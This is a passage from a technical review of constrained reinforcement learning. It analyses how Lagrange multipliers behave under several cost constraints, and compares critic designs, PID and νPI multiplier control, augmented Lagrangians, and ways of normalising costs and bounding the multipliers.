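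When constraint gradients are nearly parallel, the multipliers are unique but very sensitive to changes in the reward gradient. If two unit-length constraint gradients have a cosine of 0.99, a change of size 0.1 in the reward gradient can raise one correct multiplier by 0.71 and lower the other by the same amount. The correct values may then move faster than dual ascent can follow, especially since their difference is the slow mode of the linear model.

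Constraints can overlap by design. Huang and colleagues use both voltage costs because one measures how severe the violations are and the other measures how widespread they are. Both costs depend on the same voltages, so their gradients probably overlap much of the time, and neither multiplier alone would show how strongly the voltage limits bind.

### Limits that conflict

Now suppose the robot must inspect 20 rooms, each room takes 3 watt-hours, and the energy limit is 50. Inspecting every room takes 60, so no policy meets both limits. For any policy, the energy used plus three times the number of missed rooms is at least 60. Writing E for energy and M for missed rooms, with a limit of zero on M,

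(J_E − 50) + 3 J_M ≥ 10.

With a dual learning rate of 0.01, λ_E + 3λ_M therefore rises by at least 0.1 at every update, so it is at least 50 after 500 updates, regardless of the policy.

The same argument works for any number of limits. If every policy exceeds at least one limit by at least a fixed amount, then because the set of attainable costs is convex, there are non-negative weights w_i and a δ > 0 such that Σ_i w_i (J_i − d_i) ≥ δ for all policies. The weighted sum of the multipliers then grows by at least ηδ per update. Constraints with zero weight are not part of the conflict, and their multipliers can stay small. But those constraints have little effect on the policy once the multipliers of the conflicting constraints dominate the objective.

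Units also affect how much the robot violates each of the conflicting limits, a trade-off the designer should set by changing a limit. The multipliers add up past violations, so training each new policy puts the most weight on the costs with the largest accumulated violations. If the policy is fully optimised between multiplier updates, the average violations over a long run approach the combination with the smallest sum of squares. With energy in watt-hours, the robot exceeds the energy limit by 1 watt-hour and misses 3 rooms on average. With joules, it keeps to the energy limit almost exactly and misses 3.3 rooms. With kilowatt-hours, it inspects nearly every room and uses almost 60 watt-hours.

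### Barely compatible limits

Limits can also be compatible but leave only a very small margin for satisfying them all. The Slater bound in the first section caps the sum of the optimal multipliers at (P⋆ − J_R(π̄)) / φ, where φ is the margin by which a single policy π̄ satisfies every limit. The bound holds because L(π̄, λ⋆) is at most P⋆ and consists of J_R(π̄) plus at least φλ_i⋆ for each constraint i.

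With only the energy limit, a robot that stands still has a margin of 50 watt-hours. If the best policy delivers 30 parcels, the energy multiplier cannot exceed 30/50 = 0.6. Now add the inspection task, but allow the robot to miss up to four rooms. The limits are compatible, since inspecting 16 rooms takes 48 watt-hours. A margin of φ on both limits means using at most 50 − φ watt-hours and missing at most 4 − φ rooms. Since energy plus three times the missed rooms is at least 60,

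(50 − φ) + 3(4 − φ) ≥ 60,

which gives φ ≤ 0.5. If the best policy still delivers 30 parcels and π̄ none, the cap on the sum of the multipliers rises from 0.6 to 60. The two limits taken separately look generous, and the tightness appears only when one policy has to meet both.

In *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) assume that the engineer knows such a margin, and their algorithm keeps the sum of the multipliers below a fixed bound. They consider Slater's condition mild because, if the limits are known to be compatible, loosening them slightly is enough to satisfy it. But a slight loosening guarantees only a slight margin, and the bound may then be too high to be of much use.

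A cap on the sum also does not prevent imbalance, since one multiplier can take up the whole allowance.

### Moving multipliers and the critic

Multipliers also affect how the agent estimates the value of its actions. The PPO-Lagrangian algorithm described earlier has one critic for the reward and one for each cost. A simpler design subtracts the penalties from the reward and passes the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a single critic on

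r − Σ_i λ_i c_i.

A *mixed critic* is a single critic for the reward minus the weighted costs, while *dedicated critics* are separate critics for the reward and the costs. Mixed critics also occur in theoretical work, such as the constrained algorithm in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), which keeps one set of critic parameters.

A mixed critic is correct as long as the multipliers stay fixed. Its target value for a state is V_R − Σ_i λ_i V_i, where V_R is the expected future reward and V_i is the expected future cost i. If the multipliers change by Δλ_i, the target changes by −Σ_i Δλ_i V_i, even if the policy and the environment stay the same. In the first section's example, the energy multiplier rose by 0.1 in one update while the robot used 60 watt-hours per episode, so the target at the start of an episode dropped by 6 parcels (ignoring discounting). Changes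 in the other multipliers also shift the target.

The resulting error has a pattern. Suppose the critic still reflects the old multipliers when the agent computes a one-step advantage with the new ones:

r − Σ_i λ_i^new c_i + γ V_old(s′) − V_old(s).

The new multiplier applies to the cost of the current step, but the old one still applies to later costs. The agent therefore gives too little weight to delayed costs while a multiplier is rising. A multiplier rises when its constraint is violated, so this error may prolong the violation and push the multiplier up further. Multi-step estimates reduce the error because they use more measured costs and rely less on the critic.

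Dedicated critics avoid this problem because V_R and V_i do not depend on the multipliers, which appear only in the weighted advantage. The critics still have to adapt as the policy changes, as in any reinforcement learning.

Moving the multipliers slowly is one way to make a mixed critic workable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives step-size conditions for a related method with learned multipliers. The step sizes all shrink over training, fastest for the multipliers, slower for the policy and slowest for the critics. Under these conditions, the method provably converges to a locally optimal policy. The multipliers eventually change so little per critic update that a mixed critic could track them too, so a bias from moving multipliers is compatible with such proofs.

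*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a simulated nuclear plant with two temperature constraints. The algorithm updates the policy and value networks faster than the multipliers, so that the agent can learn under a fixed penalty before the penalty rises. However, as Stooke and colleagues pointed out, slow multipliers allow more violation early in training.

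*Why Dedicated Critics* (Yang, Huang and Wang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that the moving target biases a mixed critic and that dedicated critics avoid this bias. In the paper's experiments on a power system with several constraints, the agent with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints, unlike the agent with a mixed critic.

In their battery study, the same three researchers made a related comparison between using one critic for all three costs and using a separate critic for each. Both versions kept the reward critic separate and used the same state encoder, policy network and multiplier updates. The table shows averages over five runs, each tested on 100 simulated days, on standard test grids with 33 and 69 connection points (buses). Voltage deviation is in thousandths of the nominal voltage per bus and step.

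| | 33 buses, merged | 33 buses, dedicated | 69 buses, merged | 69 buses, dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage deviation | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Buses outside the voltage band | 0.58% | 0.37% | 0.79% | 0.60% |
| Line overload (thousandths of a per cent) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| Operating cost (Australian dollars per day) | 1,409 | 1,382 | 3,118 | 3,061 |

Dedicated cost critics cut voltage deviation by 52% on the smaller grid and 41% on the larger one. The differences in line overload and operating cost are smaller than the reported spreads.

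These results support dedicated critics, but they don't show that the moving target is the reason. With separate critics, Huang and colleagues can standardise the advantages of each cost separately. A merged critic gives only one cost advantage, in which a cost measured in large units can outweigh the others. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better scaling.

Separate critics may also have other benefits. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compares one critic with two on a humanoid robot that has to walk and reach for targets at the same time. Policies trained with two critics reached the targets 3.5 times faster. The task combines several rewards and is not set up with cost limits and multipliers, so moving multipliers are unlikely to explain the gain.

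Dedicated critics require m + 1 value functions instead of one. In the battery study, the version with four critics and no graph encoder has 0.24 million parameters on the smaller grid, compared with 0.10 million for ordinary PPO with one critic. That is about 47,000 parameters per extra critic, which is negligible here but would matter if each critic were a large network. All the critics can learn from the same batch of episodes, so adding critics does not require more interaction with the environment.

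Another option, which takes less compute, is one network with a separate output for each value function. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* uses this design for one reward and one cost, so that both estimates stay valid when the multiplier changes. With more costs, their units matter again because the shared layers learn mostly from the outputs with the largest errors. A cost with a large numerical scale could then degrade the value estimates for the others.

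## PID control of the multipliers

PID control sets the multipliers using proportional, integral and derivative terms, of which dual ascent uses only the integral. PID control can change the multipliers sharply from one iteration to the next, and separate critics for reward and cost matter most when the multipliers change quickly. Stooke and colleagues, who brought the method to constrained reinforcement learning, used separate critics for this reason.

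### The update rule

The controller has three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. It stores a running sum I, which starts at zero, and the previous cost J_prev. After each batch of episodes it takes five steps:

1. Compute the violation, Δ = J − d (negative if there is room to spare).
2. Compute the rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, J − J_prev).
3. Update the running sum, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
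5. Store the current cost as J_prev.

The policy step then uses the new multiplier. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is dual ascent with a dual learning rate of K_I.

Suppose the delivery robot may use 50 watt-hours, K_P and K_D are both 0.02, and K_I is 0.01. The running sum has already reached 20, and the last batch used 55 watt-hours. Four more updates might look like this (the figures are invented):

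| Measured J | Δ | ∂ | I | λ with PID | λ with dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 55 | 5 | 0 | 35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 48 | −2 | 0 | 33 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 33 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

At the second update, the robot still uses too much energy, but less than before. Dual ascent raises its multiplier further, but PID control already lowers its multiplier, which damps the swings.

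The proportional term follows the current violation, Δ. When the cost holds steady at its limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so only the integral term can keep the multiplier at its correct value. K_I times the running sum must therefore equal that value, which takes the same net violation as under dual ascent. Proportional control avoids only the additional violations caused by oscillation.

The derivative term responds to a rising cost even below the limit, so it can act before any violation. The clip in step 2 keeps it from slowing a fall in cost. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control weakens the existing damping and may be prone to instability. In the linear model without the clip, with one constraint and a = α = 1, a derivative term of strength 1 lowers the first peak from 0.55 to 0.45 but weakens the damping, so that each later half-swing is 30% the size of the one before, up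 from 16%.

### Windup on both sides of the limit

Clipping the running sum at zero prevents windup while the constraint is satisfied. Suppose the robot's energy use stays at only 30 watt-hours for 100 updates. Without the clip, the sum would fall to −2,000, and a later excess of 10 watt-hours at each update would take 200 updates to bring it back to zero. With the clip, the sum stays at zero, so the integral term starts to rise at the first update with an excess.

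The clip does not stop the multiplier from growing during a long violation. In the earlier recharging example, dual ascent needed 2,000 updates to bring the multiplier down from 2.4 to 0.4. A proportional gain of 1 reduces this only to 1,900 updates, because the slack is just 0.1 after the robot has learned to recharge.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, met this problem in practice. They found that the sum grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, and that their multiplier still oscillated under ordinary PID control. They replaced the sum with a weighted average,

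I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

An average cannot exceed the largest violation it includes. In the recharging example, the average stays below 0.8, while the plain sum reaches 240. With w = 0.1, the average returns to zero 21 updates after the robot learns to recharge.

Using an average for the integral term I leaves a permanent violation. Once the updates settle, the average equals the current violation Δ, so λ = (K_P + K_I)Δ. If the gains add up to 4, a multiplier of 0.4 needs a violation of 0.1, so the robot runs out of charge twice as often as the limit allows. The leaky multipliers of dual regularisation have the same fault. The paper's pseudocode, unlike its formula, updates I only when Δ exceeds I, so the average can rise but never fall.

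Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested their algorithm on two tasks with one cost limit of 25. The algorithm violated the limit less often during training than the other algorithms did, but it also used different critics and explored more cautiously, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the average.

### Experiments with one cost

Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks in which robots incur costs by touching hazards. Their main comparison used four tasks:

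| Task | What the robot does | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | A simple robot drives to goals | 25 |
| CarButton1 | A car presses buttons | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | A four-legged robot walks to goals | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | The same robot presses buttons | 200 |

The experiments combined a wide range of K_I values with K_P = 0, 0.25 or 1, averaging four runs per setting. Each setting was scored by its total constraint violation over all training iterations, with no credit for iterations below the limit. Proportional control reduced this total in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

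In DoggoGoal2, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to about 0.1. An engineer could therefore choose a K_I that is off from the best value by a factor of ten or more and still get a good run.

A high K_I also removes oscillations without a proportional term, but it lowers return. In DoggoButton1, K_I = 0.1 made the multiplier jump between extremes, so the weight in the policy step switched between reward and cost. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the agent could improve its return at every iteration.

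Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term separately. In DoggoButton1, it removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral (PI) control. In PointGoal1, they raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 after five million steps, and the derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit.

All these experiments used one cost. The paper defines the constrained problem with several costs but then considers only "a single, all-encompassing cost", stating in a footnote that standard techniques extend the analysis to multiple constraints. The equations do extend easily, but that does not show that the controller remains as easy to tune.

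### One controller per constraint

The direct extension gives each constraint its own controller, so m constraints need 3m gains. The controllers also disturb one another because they all act on the same policy. If two unit-length cost gradients have a cosine of −0.9, a policy step that lowers the first cost by one unit raises the second by 0.9, and the second controller then raises its multiplier to counter the increase.

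The linear model shows what one shared proportional gain β can do. Each mode now follows

s² + (a + βσ²)s + ασ² = 0,

so its damping rises from a to a + βσ². The modes that swing most gain the most damping. For ten identical constraints, with a = α = 1 and the same starting point as before:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio (1 means no swings) | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Size of each half-swing relative to the last | 60% | under 0.1% |
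| Peak violation | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Violation alone, summed over time | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Violation minus slack, summed over time | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last row does not change because the integral term still has to build up the same multipliers.

Two partly overlapping constraints give a less favourable picture. With a cosine of 0.9 between their gradients, the sum of their multipliers swings and the difference settles slowly. Setting β = 0.5 cuts each half-swing of the sum from 29% to 4% of the one before. The time constant of the difference goes from 8.9 to 9.4, so the split between the two constraints takes slightly longer to correct. For weak modes the time constant is approximately

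a/(ασ²) + β/α,

and proportional control can only add to it.

Proportional control can still speed up the weak mode indirectly, because a better damped system tolerates a larger α. Without proportional control, α had to fall to 0.13 to stop the sum from oscillating, and the time constant of the difference was then 75. With β = 0.5, α can be 0.50 and the time constant is 20. With β = 2, α can be 3.0 and the time constant is 2.8. PID control therefore damps shared swings directly, but it helps with a slow split only if the engineer also raises the integral gain.

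PID control does not remove multiplier imbalance caused by differing units or duplicate constraints. Units affect the proportional term as strongly as they affect dual ascent, so in the earlier example with collisions and kilowatt-hours, a shared K_P would act 62,500 times as strongly on collisions as on energy. Unit problems require separate gains or normalised costs. The difference between the running sums of the two duplicate collision counters also still drifts at random.

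### Noise and finite steps

In continuous time, the linear model stays stable for any β ≥ 0. Actual training proceeds in steps, which puts a ceiling on the gain. Let the policy step size be h and the integral gain η, with the multipliers moving first. For m identical constraints, the updates are stable only if

2h(a + βm) + hηm < 4.

With a = 1 and both step sizes at 0.05, the model is stable with almost 1,560 copies when there is no proportional control. A proportional gain of β = 0.5 reduces that limit to 74. With ten copies, β must stay below about 3.9.

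Noise is likely to matter sooner. Suppose the measured number of collisions has a standard deviation of one. With K_I = 0.01, a typical error changes the multiplier by 0.01. With K_P = 0.5, the same error immediately changes it by 0.5, almost as much as the correct multiplier of 0.6 in the two-counter example.

Proportional control can raise or lower the variance of the true cost, because it also damps the swings that noise sets off. With a = α = 1 and ten copies that share the same noisy measurement, setting β = 0.5 lowers this variance by 42%. At β = 1 the benefit is gone, and at β = 2 the variance is almost twice what it is without proportional control.

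Stooke and colleagues smoothed the cost estimates to limit this noise. Their proportional term used a moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each iteration. This reduces the standard deviation of independent errors by 84%, but delays the signal by 19 iterations on average. For the derivative term, they kept 90% of the old value and compared costs 15 iterations apart.

The delay from smoothing weakens the damping most when oscillations are fast, and redundant constraints make them faster. With policy steps of 0.05, an oscillation in the linear model lasts about 145 iterations with one constraint and about 40 with ten copies of it. For steady oscillations of these lengths, the same smoothing leaves about 60% of the proportional damping with one constraint and 12% with ten copies. A smoothing constant that works for one constraint may therefore be too slow for several overlapping ones.

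### νPI and momentum

Sohrabi and colleagues built the smoothing into the update rule. Their νPI algorithm, named after the Greek letter nu, keeps a moving average ξ of the violation and sets

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)Δ,

λ = λ_0 + κ_P ξ + κ_I ΣΔ,

with a clip at zero for inequality constraints. Here λ_0 is the starting multiplier, κ_P and κ_I are the gains, and ν sets the amount of smoothing. With ν = 0 this is PI control. If the two gains are also equal, it is the optimistic update applied to the multiplier.

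νPI also explains why momentum fails to stop the oscillations. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that its usual form, with step size η and momentum coefficient b, is νPI with ν = b and

κ_I = η/(1 − b),  κ_P = −ηb/(1 − b)².

Positive momentum thus amounts to a negative proportional gain. For η = 0.01 and b = 0.9, κ_I is 0.1 and κ_P is −0.9. In the linear model, on swings much longer than ten updates, this negative gain cancels nine-tenths of the damping of a single constraint with a = 1, and with two identical copies of the constraint the damping becomes negative. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, never gives a positive κ_P. Negative momentum does, but an engineer cannot then choose the two gains independently.

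The tests of νPI included several constraints at once, unlike the Safety Gym experiments, but none involved reinforcement learning. In one test, a classifier had to give positive predictions at the same rate to ten groups defined by race and gender. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified the noise and made training unstable, even though the multipliers were updated only once per pass through the data, using the exact violation over the whole training set. With ν = 0.99, νPI settled faster than gradient ascent and reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. The largest violation ended near 1.7 percentage points for both methods.

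These ten constraints are redundant. The overall rate is the average of the group rates weighted by group size, so the ten deviations from it, weighted the same way, always add up to zero. As with the duplicate collision counters, the multipliers can be stable without being unique.

The other test limited the share of active weights to 30% in each of several layers of an image classifier. Gradient ascent overshot the limit by 5.2 to 27.8 percentage points, depending on the layer. With νPI, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. The same κ_P of 8 worked for every layer.

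This result is encouraging, but it comes from the easiest kind of multi-constraint problem for a shared gain. All the limits use the same unit, and each applies to the weights of a different layer, so the constraint gradients are orthogonal. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, costs usually depend on the same policy parameters.

When Sohrabi and colleagues raised κ_P in a version of this task with one limit, the overshoot shrank steadily. Once κ_P was high enough, the share of active weights was still above its limit when training ended. They suggest starting with a κ_P large enough to have a clear effect and then searching over κ_I.

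### Augmented Lagrangians and one multiplier per state

The augmented Lagrangian's penalty on the squared violation provides the same damping by another route. With a penalty of strength c, the total weight on the cost gradient is

λ + c(J − d),

which is PI control with K_P = c. For an inequality constraint, one clips the total at zero.

The friction matrix for PI control contains the same curvature as the penalty's additional term, because the λ in its term λ∇²g already includes the proportional part. Stooke and colleagues count the absence of a separate curvature term as an advantage of PI control, but this is only a difference in notation. The classical augmented Lagrangian method differs from PI control mainly in timing, since it optimises the policy almost fully before each multiplier update. It then adds c times the violation to λ, which makes the integral and proportional gains equal.

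*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) applies the method to an extreme case with one constraint for every state. From each state x, the expected future cost F(x) must stay within a limit. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so a neural network computes the multiplier λ(x) from the state x.

Sharing parameters adds another kind of coupling. If the network learns by gradient ascent, a violation in one state also raises the multipliers of similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead compute a target for each sampled state,

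max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

and train the network to match it. The penalty strength ρ grows by 1% whenever the violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5. Every 200 policy steps the network takes five small steps towards the targets. Where the clip does not act, the first of these has the same direction as gradient ascent. If the targets stay fixed, the later steps can correct changes that spilled over into other states.

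The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that the costs are convex in it, and that the networks can represent any function exactly. The experiments covered eight tasks, with five runs and one cost signal per task. The new method was more stable than a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent. Oscillations also increased when the augmented Lagrangian was kept but the network was trained by gradient ascent, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

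All the multipliers in this study apply to the same cost, measured in the same unit, at different states. The results therefore provide little evidence about balancing collisions against energy.

### Independent tests of PID control

The same study included a PID controller with a single multiplier as a baseline. The controller partly damped the oscillations but often reduced return, and it was too cautious in the harder button-pressing tasks. The paper also states that PID control often fails to beat gradient ascent, but its source for that claim is an earlier version of the study by Spoor and colleagues.

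An earlier paper, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), compared PID control with dual ascent on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both were baselines for the paper's own method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state so that every episode can respect the limit. Each task had one constraint, and the PID gains were K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01. Training was somewhat more stable with PID control, but even after considerable tuning there was no significant difference in performance from TRPO with dual ascent.

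In a task where a simple robot drives to a goal under a cost limit of 20, the average cost was 18.2 with PID control and 19.2 with dual ascent. Both methods control only the average, and one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more with either method. In a second task, with a robot arm and a limit of 10, the 99th percentile of cost was 10.9 with PID control and 14.9 with dual ascent, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged in that task.

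Spoor and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the three. They tested fixed multipliers, gradient ascent and PID control on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task, ten runs per setting and one constraint at a time. Counting the results over the last 5% of training gives:

| | Fixed | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost within the tighter limit (of 8 tasks) | 6 | 7 | 3 |
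| Average cost within the looser limit (of 8 tasks) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Highest return among methods within the limit (of 16 settings) | 2 | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, no method kept its average cost within the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is best overall and that the ranking depends on the task and the limit. Results often varied widely between runs, so several of these wins could change with other random seeds.

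The results depend heavily on the gains. Spoor and colleagues used a single PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they acknowledge that a broader search would be more informative. When the two gains are equal, the proportional term adds no more than one extra update of the running sum. In the linear model with step sizes of 0.05, equal gains raise the damping of a single constraint by only 5%. The settings that worked for Stooke and colleagues included K_P = 1 with K_I = 0.001, a ratio of 1,000.

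The comparison was therefore mostly between a fast and a slow integral controller. Under the update rules given in the paper, gradient ascent had a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times the PID controller's integral gain. A slow multiplier would explain why PID control did worst under the tighter limits. In the task where a simple robot drives to a goal, PID control ended with an average cost of 27.5 under a limit of 10. At that level of violation, its integral term grows by less than 0.002 per update.

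## Normalising costs and multipliers

Even with PID control, a cost recorded in joules moves its multiplier differently from the same cost in kilowatt-hours. Normalisation deals with such differences of scale, and can mean rescaling the costs, rescaling their gradients or advantages, or bounding the multipliers. These operations address different faults, so an implementation may need more than one.

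### Dividing each cost by its limit

The simplest rescaling replaces the constraint J_i ≤ d_i with J_i/d_i ≤ 1. If λ̃_i is the multiplier on this normalised cost, dual ascent becomes

λ̃_i ← max(0, λ̃_i + η (J_i/d_i − 1)).

A smaller unit makes J_i and d_i larger by the same factor s, so J_i/d_i and its gradient stay the same. This removes the s² distortion of the effective dual learning rate. In the earlier example with collisions and kilowatt-hours, both costs were twice their limits, so with η = 0.01 each multiplier now rises by 0.01, whereas before they rose by 0.25 and 0.001. The correct value of λ̃_i is λ_i⋆ d_i, which measures how strongly each constraint binds.

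Dividing each cost by its limit makes violations comparable as percentages, but some costs are still harder to reduce by 1% than others. With this scaling, halving a limit also quadruples the constraint's effective dual learning rate, so a run that was stable under the old limit may oscillate under the new one.

Dividing a cost by its limit becomes a serious problem when the limit is near zero. With a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode, a robot that collides once per episode has a normalised cost of 100, and the effective dual learning rate is 10,000 times what it would be without the division. If the limit is zero, the ratio is undefined.

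The same difficulty arises when benchmarks score finished policies. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a small constant ε to both the cost J and the limit d, giving (J + ε)/(d + ε), which is still below 1 exactly when the cost is below its limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) subtracts a minimum cost from the numerator and adds ε = 0.1 only to the denominator. If the minimum is zero, a policy with a cost of 0.05 scores 0.5 under a limit of zero and passes as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) avoids the problem by using only limits of 5 and 10.

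These scores are not evidence that the division stabilises training. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses the normalised cost only to report results. An engineer who used ε in training would also have to choose its value to suit the unit of each cost, since 0.1 joules is far less energy than 0.1 kilowatt-hours.

When the limit is zero or very small, a tolerance can serve as the scale instead. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trains a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery must end each trip close to a target charge. It divides any deviation beyond the tolerance by that tolerance and clips the result, so one very bad trip cannot dominate the batch. It applies this to the advantages but updates the multiplier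 with the raw violation.

### Costs as frequencies

Roy and colleagues avoid units by using indicator costs, which are 1 at each step where a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost over a batch is the share of steps with that behaviour, so the limit is a frequency, such as at most 1% of steps in lava. An engineer can usually choose such a limit without first training an unconstrained agent to see what costs are typical.

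An indicator cost counts a light touch and a violent crash alike. Frequencies also differ in scale. In their task with five constraints, Roy and colleagues set limits ranging from 1% of steps in lava to 40% of steps off the ground. Exceeding either limit by half produces a violation of 0.005 for lava and 0.2 for leaving the ground, so the lava multiplier rises 40 times more slowly. Dividing each constraint by its limit would equalise these speeds but would also raise lava's effective dual learning rate 1,600-fold relative to that of the off-ground constraint.

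The rates of rare events are also hard to measure. An agent exactly at a 1% limit on time in lava spends about 20 steps there in a batch of 2,000. If the steps were independent, the standard deviation would be 4.4 steps, or 22% of the limit. The real noise is probably larger because an agent that enters lava tends to stay there for several steps.

### Rescaling the gradients

Changing the scale of the reward also changes a training run. Stooke and colleagues consider two tasks that are identical except that one gives ten times the reward. The best policy is the same for both, but the correct multiplier is ten times as large for the task with the larger reward. To get the same training run on that task, an engineer would have to increase the starting multiplier and all the PID gains tenfold.

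Their solution is to stretch or shrink the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

(1 − u) ∇J_R − u β ∇J, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J‖.

The two terms have equal length at λ = 1. They must cancel when a limit binds at a smooth optimum, so the correct multiplier is 1 regardless of the scales of reward and cost.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rescaling in PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and PI control, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the rescaling, multiplying the rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the controller's gains by ten. With it, the curves for cost, return and multiplier were nearly identical at all three scales.

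The test had a single cost. The obvious extension to several costs gives each its own β_i, but the correct multipliers then depend on the angles between the gradients. For two constraints that bind equally, each multiplier is 0.71 if their gradients are orthogonal and 2.24 if the cosine between them is −0.9. If the gradients are identical, only the sum of the multipliers is determined, and it equals 1.

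The scheme also leaves the violation in its original unit, so a multiplier still rises faster when its cost is measured in joules than in kilowatt-hours. Dividing the violation by the limit removes this dependence on the unit. Rescaling can also amplify noise. If the robot hardly ever collides, the estimated collision gradient is mostly noise, and rescaling makes it as long as the reward gradient.

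### Standardising advantages before or after weighting

Standardising advantages has a similar effect and does not require a separate gradient for each cost. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) standardises the advantages of each cost by their own mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. It adds the violation in the form

((1 − γ)(J_i − d_i) + μ_i) / σ_i.

Every quantity in the formula except γ scales with the unit of the cost, so the unit cancels. The method uses fixed penalty weights, but the formula could also provide the violation for a learned multiplier.

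With several costs, it matters whether the algorithm standardises before or after applying the multipliers. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied this for a method that has no critic. It samples a group of attempts from the same starting situation and standardises their returns within the group. If the algorithm first forms the weighted sum S of reward and costs and then standardises it, each component j has an effective weight of

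λ_j σ_j / σ_S,

where σ_j is the component's standard deviation within the group and σ_S is that of the sum. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a cost has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, the effective weights are 0.62 for the reward and 0.78 for the cost. Changing one multiplier also changes σ_S, and with it the effective weight of everything else.

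Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders on a driving benchmark by fine-tuning a model to plan a car's path. Three constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. When they standardised after weighting, the weight on the drivable-area constraint approached its maximum of 1, but compliance with it stayed below the 99% target throughout training. Progress along the route continued to improve even though its weight was close to zero.

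The formula suggests a reason. If all attempts in a group stay in the drivable area, or all leave it, the drivable-area cost does not vary within the group. If the other costs do not vary either, σ_S equals λ_R σ_R, where λ_R is the reward's weight. The reward's effective weight is then 1, however small λ_R is.

With standardisation first, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. On real test scenes it reached 92.8%, compared with 88.7% for the other order, though both fell short of 99%. The rates of avoiding at-fault collisions were almost the same, at 95.7% and 95.5%. In a test on school mathematics problems, with correctness as one of three constraints, standardising first gave more correct answers at all three model sizes. For the largest model, the share of correct answers rose from 73.1% to 88.7%.

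Standardising first can make the same violation count for more in one starting situation than in another, because each group has its own spread. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original objective. Standardising can also give rare violations very large values. One violation in a group of 16 has a standardised cost of 3.9, and one in a group of 1,000 would have a cost of 32.

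Rownak and colleagues limit a similar effect for returns by setting a minimum divisor that grows with the average size of the return. They also standardise each time step separately, because their constraint applies only at the end of a 3,605-step trip, where the remaining returns vary least. Dividing by a single spread for the whole trip would make the final advantages too small.

### Bounding the multipliers

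Rescaling does not stop a multiplier from growing during a long violation. Dividing the policy objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do for one cost, at least bounds its effect on the policy step. With several costs, the weighted advantage becomes

A = (A_R − Σ_i λ_i A_i) / (1 + Σ_i λ_i).

The absolute values of the weights on the reward and the costs now add up to 1, and the ratios between the weights do not change. The multipliers themselves can still grow too large while a constraint remains violated.

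Roy and colleagues bound the multipliers with a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each constraint has a parameter z_i, and the reward has a dummy parameter a_0:

λ_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(a_0) + Σ_k exp(z_k)),

λ_0 = 1 − Σ_i λ_i.

The policy maximises λ_0 J_R − Σ_i λ_i (J_i − d_i). The multiplier update changes z_i instead of λ_i. The ratio λ_i/λ_0 equals exp(z_i − a_0), so adding a fixed amount to z_i multiplies the constraint's weight relative to the reward by a fixed factor.

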